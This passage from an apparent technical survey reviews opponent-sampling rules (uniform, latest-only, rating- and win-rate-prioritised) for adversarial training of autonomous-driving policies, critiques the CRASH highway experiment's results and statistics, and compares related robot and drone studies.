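The rule moves training away from the weak adversary but gives the two strong ones nearly equal shares, because an expected score can't exceed 1. If every adversary is much stronger than the ego, all the expected scores are close to 1 and the rule chooses almost uniformly. It becomes more selective as the ego improves. With the ego at 1500 and β = 1, the shares are 3%, 41% and 56%.

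### Priority by win rate

Vinyals and colleagues use the learner's measured win rate against each opponent instead of a rating. They call the method prioritised fictitious self-play. If *x*_i is the learner's win rate against opponent *i*, the probability of choosing that opponent is

$$P(i)=\frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}$$

Their default weighting is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, which favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger *p* concentrates training on fewer opponents. They do not fix *p*. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) set it to 2 in *TiZero*, for a system that learned to play simulated eleven-a-side football. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) use a much lower value, 1/2, for a fighting game in *FootsiesGym*.

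For a driving ego, 1 − *x* is the crash rate, so TiZero's weight is the square of the crash rate. The rating rule in *CRASH* has the same form when β = 2, except that it uses a crash rate predicted from two ratings, while prioritised fictitious self-play uses a measured one.

AlphaStar also has a second weighting, *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents near the learner's own level. Vinyals and colleagues use it when a learner is struggling, because games against much stronger opponents can also be wasted. Suppose three adversaries make the ego crash in 5%, 30% and 80% of episodes. Their shares of the training are then:

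| Weight | Crash rate 5% | Crash rate 30% | Crash rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − *x*)^(1/2) | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| (1 − *x*)² | 0.3% | 12% | 87% |
| *x*(1 − *x*) | 11% | 50% | 38% |

The argument for favouring hard opponents is that a rare but effective attack barely affects the average result. An ego trained on a uniform mixture of twenty adversaries can do well overall and still crash nearly every time against one of them. Vinyals and colleagues describe uniform sampling as maximising the average result and the (1 − *x*)^*p* weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result. Maximising the worst result is closer to the max–min objective of adversarial training.

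In driving, the hardest adversary may be one that no driver could survive. Suppose one adversary rams the ego and causes a crash in 95% of episodes, while four others each cause crashes in 20%. The squared weight gives the ramming adversary 85% of the training, and because the ego can't learn to survive it, that share rises as the ego improves against the others. With *x*(1 − *x*), the ramming adversary gets only 7%. A team that uses the squared weight should therefore first remove adversaries whose crashes are mostly unavoidable. Rating-based priority has the same weakness, since ramming earns a high rating.

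The squared weight can also hide forgetting. An opponent that the learner always beats has a weight of zero, so the learner never meets it again. If the learner then forgets how to beat it, training games won't reveal this. AlphaStar has separate processes that keep re-estimating the win rates. Its main agents, the policies it is meant to improve, play 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against prioritised past players. The remaining 15% are against old versions they can no longer beat and policies trained specifically to exploit them. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which describes a system for a card game, has a simpler safeguard. It gives every opponent a weight of at least 0.01 and draws 30% of opponents uniformly.

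TiZero combines a fixed split between new and old opponents with prioritised sampling. In the first step, the learner plays the newest stored version 80% of the time and older ones 20% of the time, until it beats the newest in 80% of games. In the second, it plays against the whole pool with squared weights until its average win rate passes 80%, and then a copy of it joins the pool. Lin and colleagues tested the two steps on tic-tac-toe and a small version of Connect Four, with three random seeds. With both steps, the learner improved faster and ended up better than with either step alone or when playing only the newest version. These games are far simpler than driving, but the order of the steps also makes sense for an ego, which would first learn to handle the new attack and then practise whatever it had forgotten.

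### What a single rating leaves out

A rating assumes that strength is transitive. Suppose policy A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. If all pairs play equally often, each policy wins half its games and all three get the same rating. Equal ratings imply that A will win half its games against either opponent, so choosing opponents by rating makes A train equally against B and C. In fact, A wins 70% of its games against B and only 30% against C. Weighting each opponent by the square of A's loss rate against it gives C 84% of A's training.

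The same thing can happen between egos and adversaries, as in the constructed example where braking works only against the cut-in and accelerating only against the tailgater. If every ego meets every adversary equally often, all four have equal ratings. Sampling by rating then matches the braking ego with each adversary half the time, while sampling by squared win rate matches it with the tailgater 99% of the time.

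More accurate information doesn't improve training here, because the equal mixture teaches the ego to change lanes, which works against both attacks. If the team measures win rates only once per cycle, the squared rule is almost the same as training against one adversary at a time, and the ego is likely to swing between braking and accelerating. More frequent updates should help, because the cut-in regains weight as soon as the ego starts to fail against it. A smaller exponent would also keep both adversaries in training.

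Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example in which player A narrowly beats B and C, and B easily beats C. If A wins 55% of its games against each of them and B wins 95% of its games against C, B gets the highest rating, although it loses to A more often than it wins. This happens because a high win rate against a weak opponent raises a player's Elo rating.

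Ratings can also depend on the sampling rule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that when results don't fit the Elo model exactly, the final ratings depend on how often each pair plays. In the 70% cycle, if only A–B and B–C games are played, A ends up about 295 points above C on the chess scale. If only B–C and C–A games are played, C ends up about 147 points above A. A rule that uses ratings to choose opponents changes who plays whom, which changes the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues use their result to explain why ratings may never settle under such a rule.

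Bertrand and colleagues show that a cycle can be represented with two numbers per player, *u* and *v*, if the probability that player *i* beats player *j* is

$$\sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Three players spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with *u* and *v* as their coordinates, each beat the next one 70% of the time, which reproduces the cycle above.

Single ratings still have the practical advantage of needing less data. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo predicted results well on real game data that violated its assumptions, and that rating methods' performance depended strongly on how scarce the data was. AlphaStar's training produced almost 900 players, too many to measure every pairing well. Five cycles of *CRASH* produce only six egos, including the original, and five adversaries, for a total of 30 pairings. With 100 independent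 episodes per pairing, each crash rate has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. A team with a pool this small can use the measured rates directly and has little reason to reduce them to ratings.

### Choosing egos for the adversary

When the adversary's opponents are drawn from a pool, the falsification phase no longer tests only the current ego. Under uniform sampling in *CRASH*, the fifth adversary trains against five egos, so it meets the current one in 20% of episodes. It learns attacks that work against egos in general, which may help it avoid forgetting. But it has less chance to find weaknesses specific to the current ego, so that ego may still be easy to beat even if the adversary causes few crashes.

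Vinyals and colleagues train AlphaStar's main agents against a wide pool of opponents, but they train its main exploiters, which look for the main agents' weaknesses, mostly against the current main agents. Exploiters that win fewer than 20% of their games can practise against past versions. The same arrangement seems sensible for driving, because the ego has to withstand every known attack, while the adversary is most useful when it finds weaknesses in the current ego. Older egos, which are easier to beat, can help the adversary get started.

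### Looking after the pool

*CRASH* uses the simplest admission rule, storing every player at the end of its phase. Uniform sampling then picks a poorly trained adversary as often as a good one. TiZero avoids this by admitting a new version only once it wins 80% of its games on average. AlphaStar's exploiters join after beating their targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, so an exploiter that can't reach 70% doesn't hold up training. For a driving adversary, a minimum rate of avoidable crashes would be a better standard than a win rate, since an adversary could easily win by ramming the other car.

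A pool that never removes policies can fill up with similar ones. *Alpha-Kitten* adds a copy of the learner every 10,000 games and removes none, so the copies eventually outnumber the scripted and other fixed opponents. The system therefore gives the fixed opponents a minimum probability of being chosen. A driving team could do the same for scripted hazards such as sudden braking.

McDonald and colleagues limit their pool to 16 versions of the policy. Once it is full, they use reservoir sampling, which in its standard form gives every version so far the same chance of being in the pool. Their training run produces about 40 versions, so each has about a 40% chance of being in the final pool. The newest version may not be included, but this matters little because 80% of games are against the current policy. When a new version enters the pool, its win rate starts at 50% so that the learner doesn't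 skip it before there are any results.

In driving, it is risky to remove an adversary just because the ego now beats it, since the ego may forget how. The policies in *CRASH* are small networks that take up little storage, so a team can keep them all for testing even if it trains against only some of them.

Near-duplicate adversaries distort the training mixture. If three of four adversaries cut in from the left and the fourth brakes hard, uniform sampling gives 75% of episodes to the same attack. Prioritised sampling has this problem too, because each copy gets its own weight. The equilibrium weights in policy-space response oracles avoid it, since exact copies split a fixed share. Similar crash rates against every ego suggest that two adversaries are duplicates, but different manoeuvres can also cause equally many crashes. The team should therefore compare starting positions and manoeuvres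 before merging two adversaries into one entry.

All these decisions depend on reliable results. Random exploration during training can cause or prevent crashes, so after each phase Kulkarni and colleagues turn it off and hold a tournament in which the new player plays every stored opponent for 100 episodes.

The first adversary plays one ego, the second plays two, and so on, for 15 pairings over five cycles. The egos' tournaments add another 15. The total of 30 pairings, or 3,000 episodes, covers every ego against every adversary once. The training curves for a single adversary in *CRASH* extend to about 400,000 episodes, so a team could easily repeat the measurements several times within each hardening phase to keep the win rates current as the ego changes.

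## The direct comparison on a two-lane highway

Kulkarni and colleagues trained driving policies on the same two-lane road with latest-only, uniform and prioritised sampling of training opponents. This appears to be the only direct comparison of the three rules in driving. They conclude that uniform sampling works best. Their results are good evidence that it reduces forgetting, but much weaker evidence that it produces an ego that can withstand new attacks.

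### Set-up

The experiment runs in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. The ego and the adversary are both DQN policies. The ego earns reward for moving forward and avoiding collisions.

E0 is the ego before any hardening. In the first cycle, adversary V1 trains against E0, and the ego then trains against V1 and becomes E1. V2 trains next, and after five cycles there are five adversaries and six egos. Each player starts each phase from its previous parameters.

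Kulkarni and colleagues report one five-cycle run for each rule. They tested every ego in a run against every adversary from that run, for 100 episodes per pairing. The table gives the crash rates for four of the six egos.

| Rule | Ego | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only | E0 | 86% | 79% | 36% | 28% | 69% | 60% | 86% |
| Latest-only | E2 | 32% | 29% | 67% | 17% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
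| Latest-only | E4 | 83% | 80% | 74% | 17% | 77% | 66% | 83% |
| Latest-only | E5 | 62% | 58% | 61% | 58% | 20% | 52% | 62% |
| Uniform | E0 | 80% | 74% | 40% | 67% | 57% | 64% | 80% |
| Uniform | E2 | 24% | 31% | 44% | 47% | 44% | 38% | 47% |
| Uniform | E4 | 33% | 36% | 37% | 24% | 34% | 33% | 37% |
| Uniform | E5 | 31% | 43% | 28% | 50% | 39% | 38% | 50% |
| Prioritised | E0 | 83% | 67% | 37% | 49% | 44% | 56% | 83% |
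| Prioritised | E2 | 38% | 27% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 35% | 44% |
| Prioritised | E4 | 55% | 55% | 52% | 15% | 63% | 48% | 63% |
| Prioritised | E5 | 52% | 92% | 56% | 63% | 26% | 58% | 92% |

Each adversary, including V1, is a different policy in the latest-only run than in the uniform run, so two numbers in the same column come from different tests.

### Forgetting under latest-only sampling

In the latest-only run, every phase seemed to work. Each new adversary made the newest ego crash in 67% to 87% of episodes, and each hardening phase then cut the crash rate against that adversary to between 17% and 40%. The final ego crashed in 20% of episodes against V5.

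Against each of the four older adversaries, however, the final ego crashed in 58% to 62% of episodes. E4 had done worse, crashing in 83% of episodes against V1 and 80% against V2, almost exactly as often as E0, which had no adversarial training.

This looks more like forgetting than strategic cycling. E2 crashed in 32% of episodes against V1, 29% against V2 and 17% against V4. E4 also crashed in 17% of episodes against V4, although it had trained against V4 and E2 had not. One policy could therefore handle all three adversaries, and E4 lost its skill against V1 and V2 without doing any better than E2 against V4.

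The same comparison works for the last cycle. E2 crashed in 21% of episodes against V5, and E5, which had just trained against V5, crashed in 20%. V4 and V5 seem to have exploited weaknesses that the ego developed after E2.

### What the 26% figure leaves out

In their abstract, Kulkarni and colleagues state that hardening reduces the ego's collision rate by 26%. That figure is in percentage points and comes from the uniform run, where the mean crash rate fell from 64% for E0 to 38% for E5, a relative reduction of about 40%. In the latest-only run the mean fell from 60% to 52%, and in the prioritised run it rose from 56% to 58%.

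The means also do not show how badly an ego can do against a single adversary. In their worst pairings, the final egos crashed in 62% of episodes with latest-only sampling, 50% with uniform sampling and 92% with prioritised sampling.

The ranking by mean depends on when training stops. If a team kept the best ego from each run instead of the last one, it would choose E2 from the latest-only run, E4 from the uniform run and E2 from the prioritised run. Their means are 33%, 33% and 35%, so the three rules are practically equal on this measure. Their worst pairings still differ, at 67%, 37% and 44%.

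The latest-only ego's 67% crash rate needs careful interpretation because it comes from V3, which trained only against that ego. Against the other four adversaries, the ego crashed in only 25% of episodes on average. The uniform run's best ego, E4, had no equally specialised opponent, since only V5 trained against it, and did so in about a fifth of its episodes. Choosing each run's best ego from the same results used to judge it also biases the comparison in favour of all three egos.

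The table published by Kulkarni and colleagues wrongly gives the latest-only run an overall crash rate of 49%, the same as the prioritised run. The 30 latest-only entries average 55%. The correct overall averages are therefore 43% for uniform, 49% for prioritised and 55% for latest-only sampling.

### Most of the gap was there after one cycle

In the first cycle each pool has only one member, so under all three rules V1 trains against E0 and E1 trains against V1. If the sampling rule explained the final ranking, the three versions of E1 should have performed about equally.

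The three runs already differed at E1, where the mean crash rate was 58% in the latest-only run, 43% in the uniform run and 48% in the prioritised run. The uniform run's ego thus had a crash rate 15 points lower than the latest-only run's before either had faced a second adversary. After five cycles, the gap was 14 points.

The rule for choosing the ego's opponents can't have caused that early lead. It must have come from chance differences between the runs or from differences between the later adversaries, V2 to V5, which also count towards E1's mean.

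From E1 onwards, when the rules begin to differ, the uniform run improved no more than the latest-only run. The mean fell by 5 points in the uniform run and 6 in the latest-only run, and rose by 10 in the prioritised run. But the uniform run was steadier. Its mean stayed between 33% and 45% from E2 to E5, while the latest-only mean went from 33% to 59%, 66% and then 52%.

### Each ego faced its own run's adversaries

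The runs are hard to compare, mainly because the sampling rule affects how well the adversaries attack as well as how well the ego drives.

After the first cycle, the uniform run's adversaries made the newest ego crash in only 34% to 58% of episodes. Against the same ego, each new adversary's crash rate was on average 46 percentage points higher than the previous adversary's in the latest-only run, 38 points higher in the prioritised run, and only 12 points higher in the uniform run.

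The uniform egos may have been harder to beat, but their adversaries also had less practice against them, because the adversaries trained against the whole pool of egos. In the last hardening phase, the uniform ego's crash rate against V5 went from 34% to 39%. That change is small enough to be chance, so the phase brought no measurable benefit against the attack it was meant to counter.

All three runs start from E0, so its crash rate gives a rough check on the adversaries' strength. Excluding V1, the adversaries made E0 crash in 53% of episodes in the latest-only run, 60% in the uniform run and 49% in the prioritised run. On this measure, the uniform adversaries were not weak. However, they had E0 in their training pool in every cycle, while the latest-only adversaries never trained against it after V1. An adversary that often makes E0 crash may also still be unable to find the weaknesses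 of a hardened ego.

Kulkarni and colleagues note that the adversaries' mean crash rate rose most under uniform sampling, and suggest that uniform sampling balances attack and defence better. The mean rose from 40% for V1 to 47% for V5 under uniform sampling, but fell from 62% to 46% in the latest-only run and from 51% to 41% in the prioritised run. The uniform and latest-only runs differ mainly in their starting points, since V5 did almost equally well in both. V1's mean also includes five later egos, all of which had trained against it under uniform sampling. V5's mean includes only one such ego, so some rise is likely even if the adversaries don't improve.

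The test is also easier for the final egos than for E0. V1 trained only against E0 and made it crash in at least 80% of episodes in every run. No adversary trained against E5 in any run, because the experiment stopped after the fifth hardening phase. Leaving V1 out of both averages cuts the uniform run's improvement from 26 points to about 20. Measuring how easily a new attack could beat E5 would require training a fresh adversary against it.

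A test that needed less compute could have removed part of the confusion. Running the three final egos against all 15 adversaries takes 45 pairings, or 4,500 episodes, and Kulkarni and colleagues had already run 1,500 of them. The other 3,000 would have shown whether the uniform ego also does better against the adversaries from the other two runs.

### The fairest comparison in the table

V1 is the only adversary that trained the same way in every run, and it was about equally strong in each, with crash rates of 80% to 86% against E0. Later egos' performance against V1 is therefore a reasonable test of how well each rule preserves an old skill.

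| Ego | Latest-only | Uniform | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 86% | 80% | 83% |
| E1 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| E2 | 32% | 24% | 38% |
| E3 | 66% | 38% | 56% |
| E4 | 83% | 33% | 55% |
| E5 | 62% | 31% | 52% |

Under uniform sampling, the ego kept what it had learned in the first cycle. Its crash rate against V1 was 32% after one cycle and 31% after five. Under the other two rules, the ego had lost most of its early improvement by E3, and its final crash rates were 62% and 52%.

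The final egos' results against their other adversaries follow the same pattern. The latest-only ego crashed in 20% of episodes against V5 and in an average of 60% against the older four. The uniform ego crashed in 39% against V5 and an average of 38% against the older four, so it was no weaker against old attacks than against the newest one. But it crashed more often against its newest adversary than either of the other egos did against theirs.

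This is the best evidence in the experiment for an opponent pool. It fits the theory that an ego forgets attacks it no longer meets, and the 31-point gap between uniform and latest-only sampling against V1 is much larger than the difference between their means. But the uniform ego had practised heavily against V1, which made up a fifth of its episodes even in the last cycle. Its low crash rate shows that it remembered a familiar attack but doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

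### Why the prioritised ego crashed 92% of the time

In the prioritised run, the final ego, E5, crashed in 92% of episodes against V2, the highest crash rate in the whole experiment. Even E0 crashed less often against V2, in 67% of episodes.

Prioritised sampling should have prevented this. Before the last hardening phase, V2 was the most successful adversary in the pool, having caused crashes in an average of 60% of episodes against E0 to E4, compared with 40% to 51% for the other four. If the ratings had predicted those averages, V2 would have appeared in about 25% of the ego's training episodes with β = 1 and 31% with β = 2, compared with 20% under uniform sampling.

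The two attacks don't seem to require conflicting responses either, since E2 could cope with both, crashing in 27% of episodes against V2 and 32% against V5. E5 crashed in 26% of episodes against V5, only slightly less often than E2, and lost almost all its ability to survive V2.

Similar failures had also happened earlier. From E0 to E5, the crash rates against V2 were 67%, 76%, 27%, 75%, 55% and 92%. The ego learned to handle V2 in the second cycle but lost most of that ability in the third, even though V2 was still in the pool.

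One possible cause is that the rule rarely chose V2. An adversary can lose rating points while the ego is learning to beat it, whereas a new adversary enters the pool without those losses. If the ego later forgets how to handle the old adversary, that adversary's rating recovers only when the two meet again. How often the rule chose V2 also depends on unreported settings. For example, with β = 10 and ratings that matched E4's crash rates, V5 would appear in 60% of the episodes and V2 in only 15%.

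The results fit this explanation fairly well. In the prioritised run, every ego from E1 to E5 had its lowest crash rate against the newest adversary. Only three of the five egos did in the latest-only run, and two in the uniform run. The final prioritised ego's crash rate averaged 66% against the four older adversaries and was 26% against V5, a gap as large as the latest-only ego's. In practice, the prioritised rule may have behaved much like latest-only sampling.

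The ego may also have failed to learn from episodes with V2 even if they were frequent. DQN training can be unstable, and Kulkarni and colleagues may have saved the ego when its performance had temporarily dropped. A single rating may also not reflect that V2 is especially dangerous for one particular ego. A programming error is a simpler possibility.

The paper doesn't establish which of these causes is right. A count of how often the ego met each adversary would narrow them down. If V2 hardly appeared, the rating rule or its settings caused the problem, and if it made up a quarter of the episodes, the problem was in the ego's learning. Repeating only the last hardening phase a few times from E4 would show whether the 92% was due to chance. Until someone runs these checks, the prioritised run is poor evidence against prioritised sampling in general, because the method may not have trained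 the ego on the opponents it was designed to favour.

### Test error and differences between runs

With 100 independent episodes, a measured crash rate *p* has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

This is about 10 percentage points when *p* is near 50%, 8 points at 20% and 5 points at 92%. Two pairings near 50% need to differ by about 14 points before test error becomes an unlikely explanation. The uniform ego's worst result, 50% against V4, is therefore not clearly different from its 43% against V2, but test error is very unlikely to explain the prioritised ego's 92%.

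The mean over five adversaries is more precise because it uses 500 episodes. The change from E0 to E5 has a margin of error of about 6 points. The uniform run's 26-point fall is well beyond this margin, the latest-only run's 8-point fall is only just beyond it, and the prioritised run shows no measurable change.

These margins assume that the episodes are independent. If the tests contain no randomness, episodes differ only in which of the eight starting positions they use, so the true crash rate is a multiple of 12.5%. A small change in the ego that caused a crash from one more position would then raise the rate by 12.5 points. E5's 92% against V2 would mean that seven of the eight positions led to a crash, compared with four or five for E4.

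A larger uncertainty comes from training, because two runs of the same procedure can produce quite different egos. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated their falsification experiment ten times but report no repeated runs for hardening. The first cycle is effectively three runs of one procedure, so it gives a limited estimate of this variation. E1's crash rates against V1 were 40%, 32% and 24%, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

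Three values give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs, and part of that spread is test error. But if single runs have a standard deviation of about 8 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 11, so the 14-point gap between the uniform and latest-only means could easily be chance. The 31-point gap against V1 is less likely to be chance. But differences between runs may grow over five cycles, because each player trains against an opponent that is also changing, so even the 31-point gap needs repeated runs to confirm it.

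The lowest crash rate in the experiment is 15%, but the count includes ramming, so nobody knows how many of the remaining crashes a perfect driver could avoid. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how fast the hardened egos drove or how they performed in ordinary traffic, so some of the improvement could come from excessive caution. They also don't report how long each phase lasted or whether the ego kept its replay buffer between cycles. Keeping the buffer could have reduced forgetting even under latest-only sampling.

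Kulkarni and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that two cars on a two-lane road are a very simple case. With more cars, the starting positions could no longer be listed in advance, and several adversaries might learn to work together.

### Later work

Kulkarni and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in November 2024. Nobody appears to have published a replication, and the team doesn't seem to have released its code or a follow-up.

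The nearest later driving study, by Mei and colleagues, compares ways of choosing training scenarios rather than ways of choosing stored adversaries. It reports crash rates of 14.7% for a static rule, 14.9% for a rule based on the ego's history and 11.8% for one based on the ego's predicted success. Each figure has a spread of between 1 and 2.5 points, so the first two rules are indistinguishable on crash rate. *CRASH* gives no such spread for its hardening results.

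*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compared latest-only sampling with a uniform pool for a controller of two wind turbines, rather than a driving policy. It also tested the best controllers against the best adversaries from the other training methods, which *CRASH* did not do. Latest-only sampling produced the most robust controller in that test.

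## What other experiments show about opponent choice

Several other experiments with cars, robots and drones have varied the training opponents. Some draw them from a pool of past versions, as *CRASH* does. Others train a population of adversaries together, so the learner faces several current attacks at once. Driving researchers also sample from pools of scenarios in which the attacking car follows a fixed path and can't respond to the ego.

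A benefit from one kind of opponent pool doesn't guarantee a benefit from another. Past versions of an opponent help mainly if the learner forgets how to handle them, and a population of opponents helps mainly if a single adversary is too predictable.

### Past versions in simulated sumo

Bansal and colleagues compared four recency windows in a sumo game, where two simulated robots try to knock each other over or push each other out of a round ring. Each policy learned by playing against earlier copies of itself. The policies from the four training runs played one another, first with two-legged humanoid bodies and then with four-legged "ant" bodies. The table gives each policy's average result against the other three, and the remaining games were draws.

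| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest 20% of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest 50% of versions | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions equally | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Latest-only sampling had the lowest win rate with both the ant and humanoid bodies. With the ant, it won only two percentage points less often than the two intermediate windows. With the humanoid, uniform sampling lost as often overall as latest-only sampling, although it won 55% of their direct games and lost 37%.

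The best amount of history differed between the humanoid and the ant. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from playing against it. An untrained ant on a small ring is still a reasonable opponent. In *CRASH*, every stored adversary has completed a full falsification phase, so none is as weak as a humanoid that can't stand, and keeping the whole history is safer. A team that saves copies throughout each phase would collect many weak adversaries and would have more reason to sample only from a window of recent copies.

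Each win rate is an average over 30 saved versions of a policy, with 800 games per pairing. But the 30 versions seem to come from one training run per rule, so another run might give a different order. The large gaps in the humanoid game also did not appear in a later experiment with a similar wrestling game called RoboSumo. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), policies that trained against the latest version and policies that trained against random past versions each won between 49% and 51% of their games against the other.

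Sumo also differs from adversarial driving in that both players have the same body and the same aim. A sumo policy that plays against itself practises both attack and defence, while the ego policy in driving only practises defence.

### Averaging past adversaries in a lane change

Ma and colleagues tested the use of past opponents in vehicle control. The ego vehicle started in the middle of a three-lane road at 10 m/s and had ten seconds to settle into a randomly assigned lane. The adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum values. With no other cars on the road, the only possible failure was driving off it.

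They trained one ego without an adversary and two against the newest adversary, using the method of Pinto and colleagues. They trained two more with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player has two networks. One network learns a best response to the opponent's average behaviour, and the other learns to imitate the player's past behaviour. The opponent trains against this imitation, so the method needs no pool of old policies. For both methods, one adversary received the negative of the ego's reward, and the other also received the bonus for restraint.

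Only the ego that combined historical averaging with the restrained adversary was safer overall than the ego with ordinary training. It never left the road under heavy-tailed random disturbances, or when Ma and colleagues froze it and trained a new adversary against it. Each ego drove 500 episodes per test, so the true failure rate of this ego in each of these tests is probably below about 0.6%. The ordinary ego also started without failures against the new adversary, but its performance dropped quickly as that adversary improved.

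Two further tests changed the car itself. One limited how far the steering angle could change per time step, and the other varied the distance between the axles. The same ego was again safer than the ordinary one, but its average reward was slightly lower. Most of the other adversarially trained egos did worse than the ordinary ego on both safety and reward.

Ma and colleagues think that an unrestrained adversary became too strong for the ego to recover from, and that averaging made both players change more smoothly. Averaging may also have helped by weakening the adversary. If past adversaries pushed the steering left and right equally often, a Gaussian imitation of them would have a mean push of zero. In that case, the ego benefited from milder opposition, and the result is only weak evidence that remembering old attacks helps.

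The poor results of the other three egos are also partly open to doubt. All the adversarially trained egos started from an ordinary policy trained for 5,000 iterations. From that point, the ordinary ego's updates used 40 million samples, while those of each adversarially trained ego used 8 million. Ma and colleagues chose these settings to make the training times similar. The successful ego also had less data, so the shortage can't explain why it did better than the other three, but it may explain why they did worse than the ordinary ego. Each method also produced only one ego.

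For a team that trains against other cars, the more useful finding is that historical averaging didn't work with an unrestrained adversary.

### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues studied populations of adversaries with three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The adversary added its own commands to the robot's, with a strength of up to a quarter of the robot's maximum command. In the population version, each adversary started from different random parameters and learned only from the episodes it took part in.

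After training, the robots were tested without an adversary on eight unfamiliar combinations of friction on different parts of the body and the floor. The table gives the average reward over ten random seeds. The last row is for robots trained with random changes to mass and friction (domain randomisation) instead of an adversary.

| Training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
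| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of three adversaries gave the Hopper 75% more reward than training against one. Nearly all of this gain came from five of the eight tests, where the reward was about 2,100 to 2,200 with three adversaries and about 1,150 with one. In the other three tests, both rewards were between 490 and 610. For the Half Cheetah, the best population gave 13% more reward than a single adversary. For the Ant, three adversaries gave 2% more reward than one, and five gave no advantage.

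#### Attacks by adversaries from other runs

Besides testing how the robots cope with changed friction, Vinitsky and colleagues measured how well they resist new attackers by testing each robot against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with a single adversary earned a high reward against that adversary but a very low one against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained with three adversaries did well against nearly all of them.

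Each group faced only adversaries from its own training method, which complicates the comparison. Because the total number of training steps was fixed, each member of a three-adversary population got about a third of the practice of a single adversary and may have been a weaker attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the friction tests as evidence of a real improvement, but that evidence is convincing only for the Hopper and weak for the Ant. Testing the population-trained robots against the single adversaries would have been more direct. The results also average over the three adversaries from each seed, which could hide a single dangerous one.

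#### How many adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues trained the Hopper robot against populations of up to eleven adversaries. Its reward in the friction tests rose as the population grew to three, then generally declined. They suspect that each adversary in a large population gets too little training and that the robot learns to exploit the adversaries' mistakes, but they didn't test this explanation. A pool of past versions avoids this problem because its members have already finished training.

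Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots and worst on the Half Cheetah, even though the tests varied friction within the training range. The Half Cheetah had learned to do well on very slippery surfaces and did much worse on others. When Vinitsky and colleagues shifted the friction range upwards, domain randomisation became the most robust method. Uniform sampling from an opponent pool carries the same risk, since it also rewards good average performance.

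#### Training several sumo players together

Bansal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about populations after noticing that long training made a sumo player overfit to its opponent, so that it did well against familiar opponents but poorly against players trained from a different random seed. They trained three policies together, drawing each policy's opponents from the current and past versions of all three, and compared the best of them with the best of three policies trained separately. The best policy from the group was clearly better with the humanoid body and about equal with the ant.

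They suggest that ants from different runs behave too similarly for a group to add much variety. The same could happen on the two-lane road. If three adversaries with different random starts all learn to ram the ego from behind, training them takes three times as much compute as training one, and the ego learns the same thing. Before training a larger population, a driving team could train two or three adversaries against the same frozen ego and compare their attacks.

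### Past versions and a fixed league in drone racing

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing opponents for racing drones. The drones fly three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates and are rewarded for progress, race position and keeping a safe distance. A collision normally ends the race for the drones involved.

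The first group of policies trained alone and couldn't observe other drones. The second group was four policies that learned together in the same races. The third trained against its own past checkpoints, saved every 100 iterations. The fourth trained in a league, where 75% of opponents came from the learner's own history and 25% from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of those 20 had trained alone, and 16 came from different stages of a joint training run.

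Newer checkpoints were more likely to be chosen as past opponents. If the checkpoints are numbered from oldest to newest, each one's weight was almost proportional to its number. By the end of training there were about 55 checkpoints, and the newer half supplied roughly three-quarters of the opponents drawn from history.

#### Results in simulation

Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 four-drone races with randomly mixed groups of policies. Policies trained alone were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds per lap, but failed to finish most of their races. Jointly trained policies averaged 5.02 seconds and coped poorly with unfamiliar opponents. Policies trained against past checkpoints finished about 80% of their races and averaged 5.06 seconds. League policies had the highest completion rate and still averaged 4.96 seconds, so they didn't become safer by flying more slowly.

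The mixed races included the same kinds of policy as the fixed part of the league, which may have favoured the league policies. A second experiment avoided this by racing each policy against copies of itself. With four drones, the number used in training, policies trained against past checkpoints and policies trained against the league both reached about 90% completion (the average share of the race that a drone flew before crashing). With more drones, the league policies did better than the past-checkpoint policies, although their completion fell to 56% with eight.

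Across races with one to eight drones, the league policies crashed 23% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the policies that had trained alone. Most crashes were into other drones rather than gates or walls. Geles and colleagues think that policies trained against past checkpoints did worse in crowded races because they had rarely faced the risky flying of drones that ignore their competitors.

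Joint training comes closest to latest-only sampling, since each policy always faced the current versions of its three partners. The policies learned complementary racing lines and almost never collided with one another. When each raced against copies of itself, completion dropped to about 60%. Like the robots that trained with a single adversary, they had adapted to their partners rather than to opponents in general. The experiment didn't directly test latest-only sampling, because no learner trained only against the newest version of itself.

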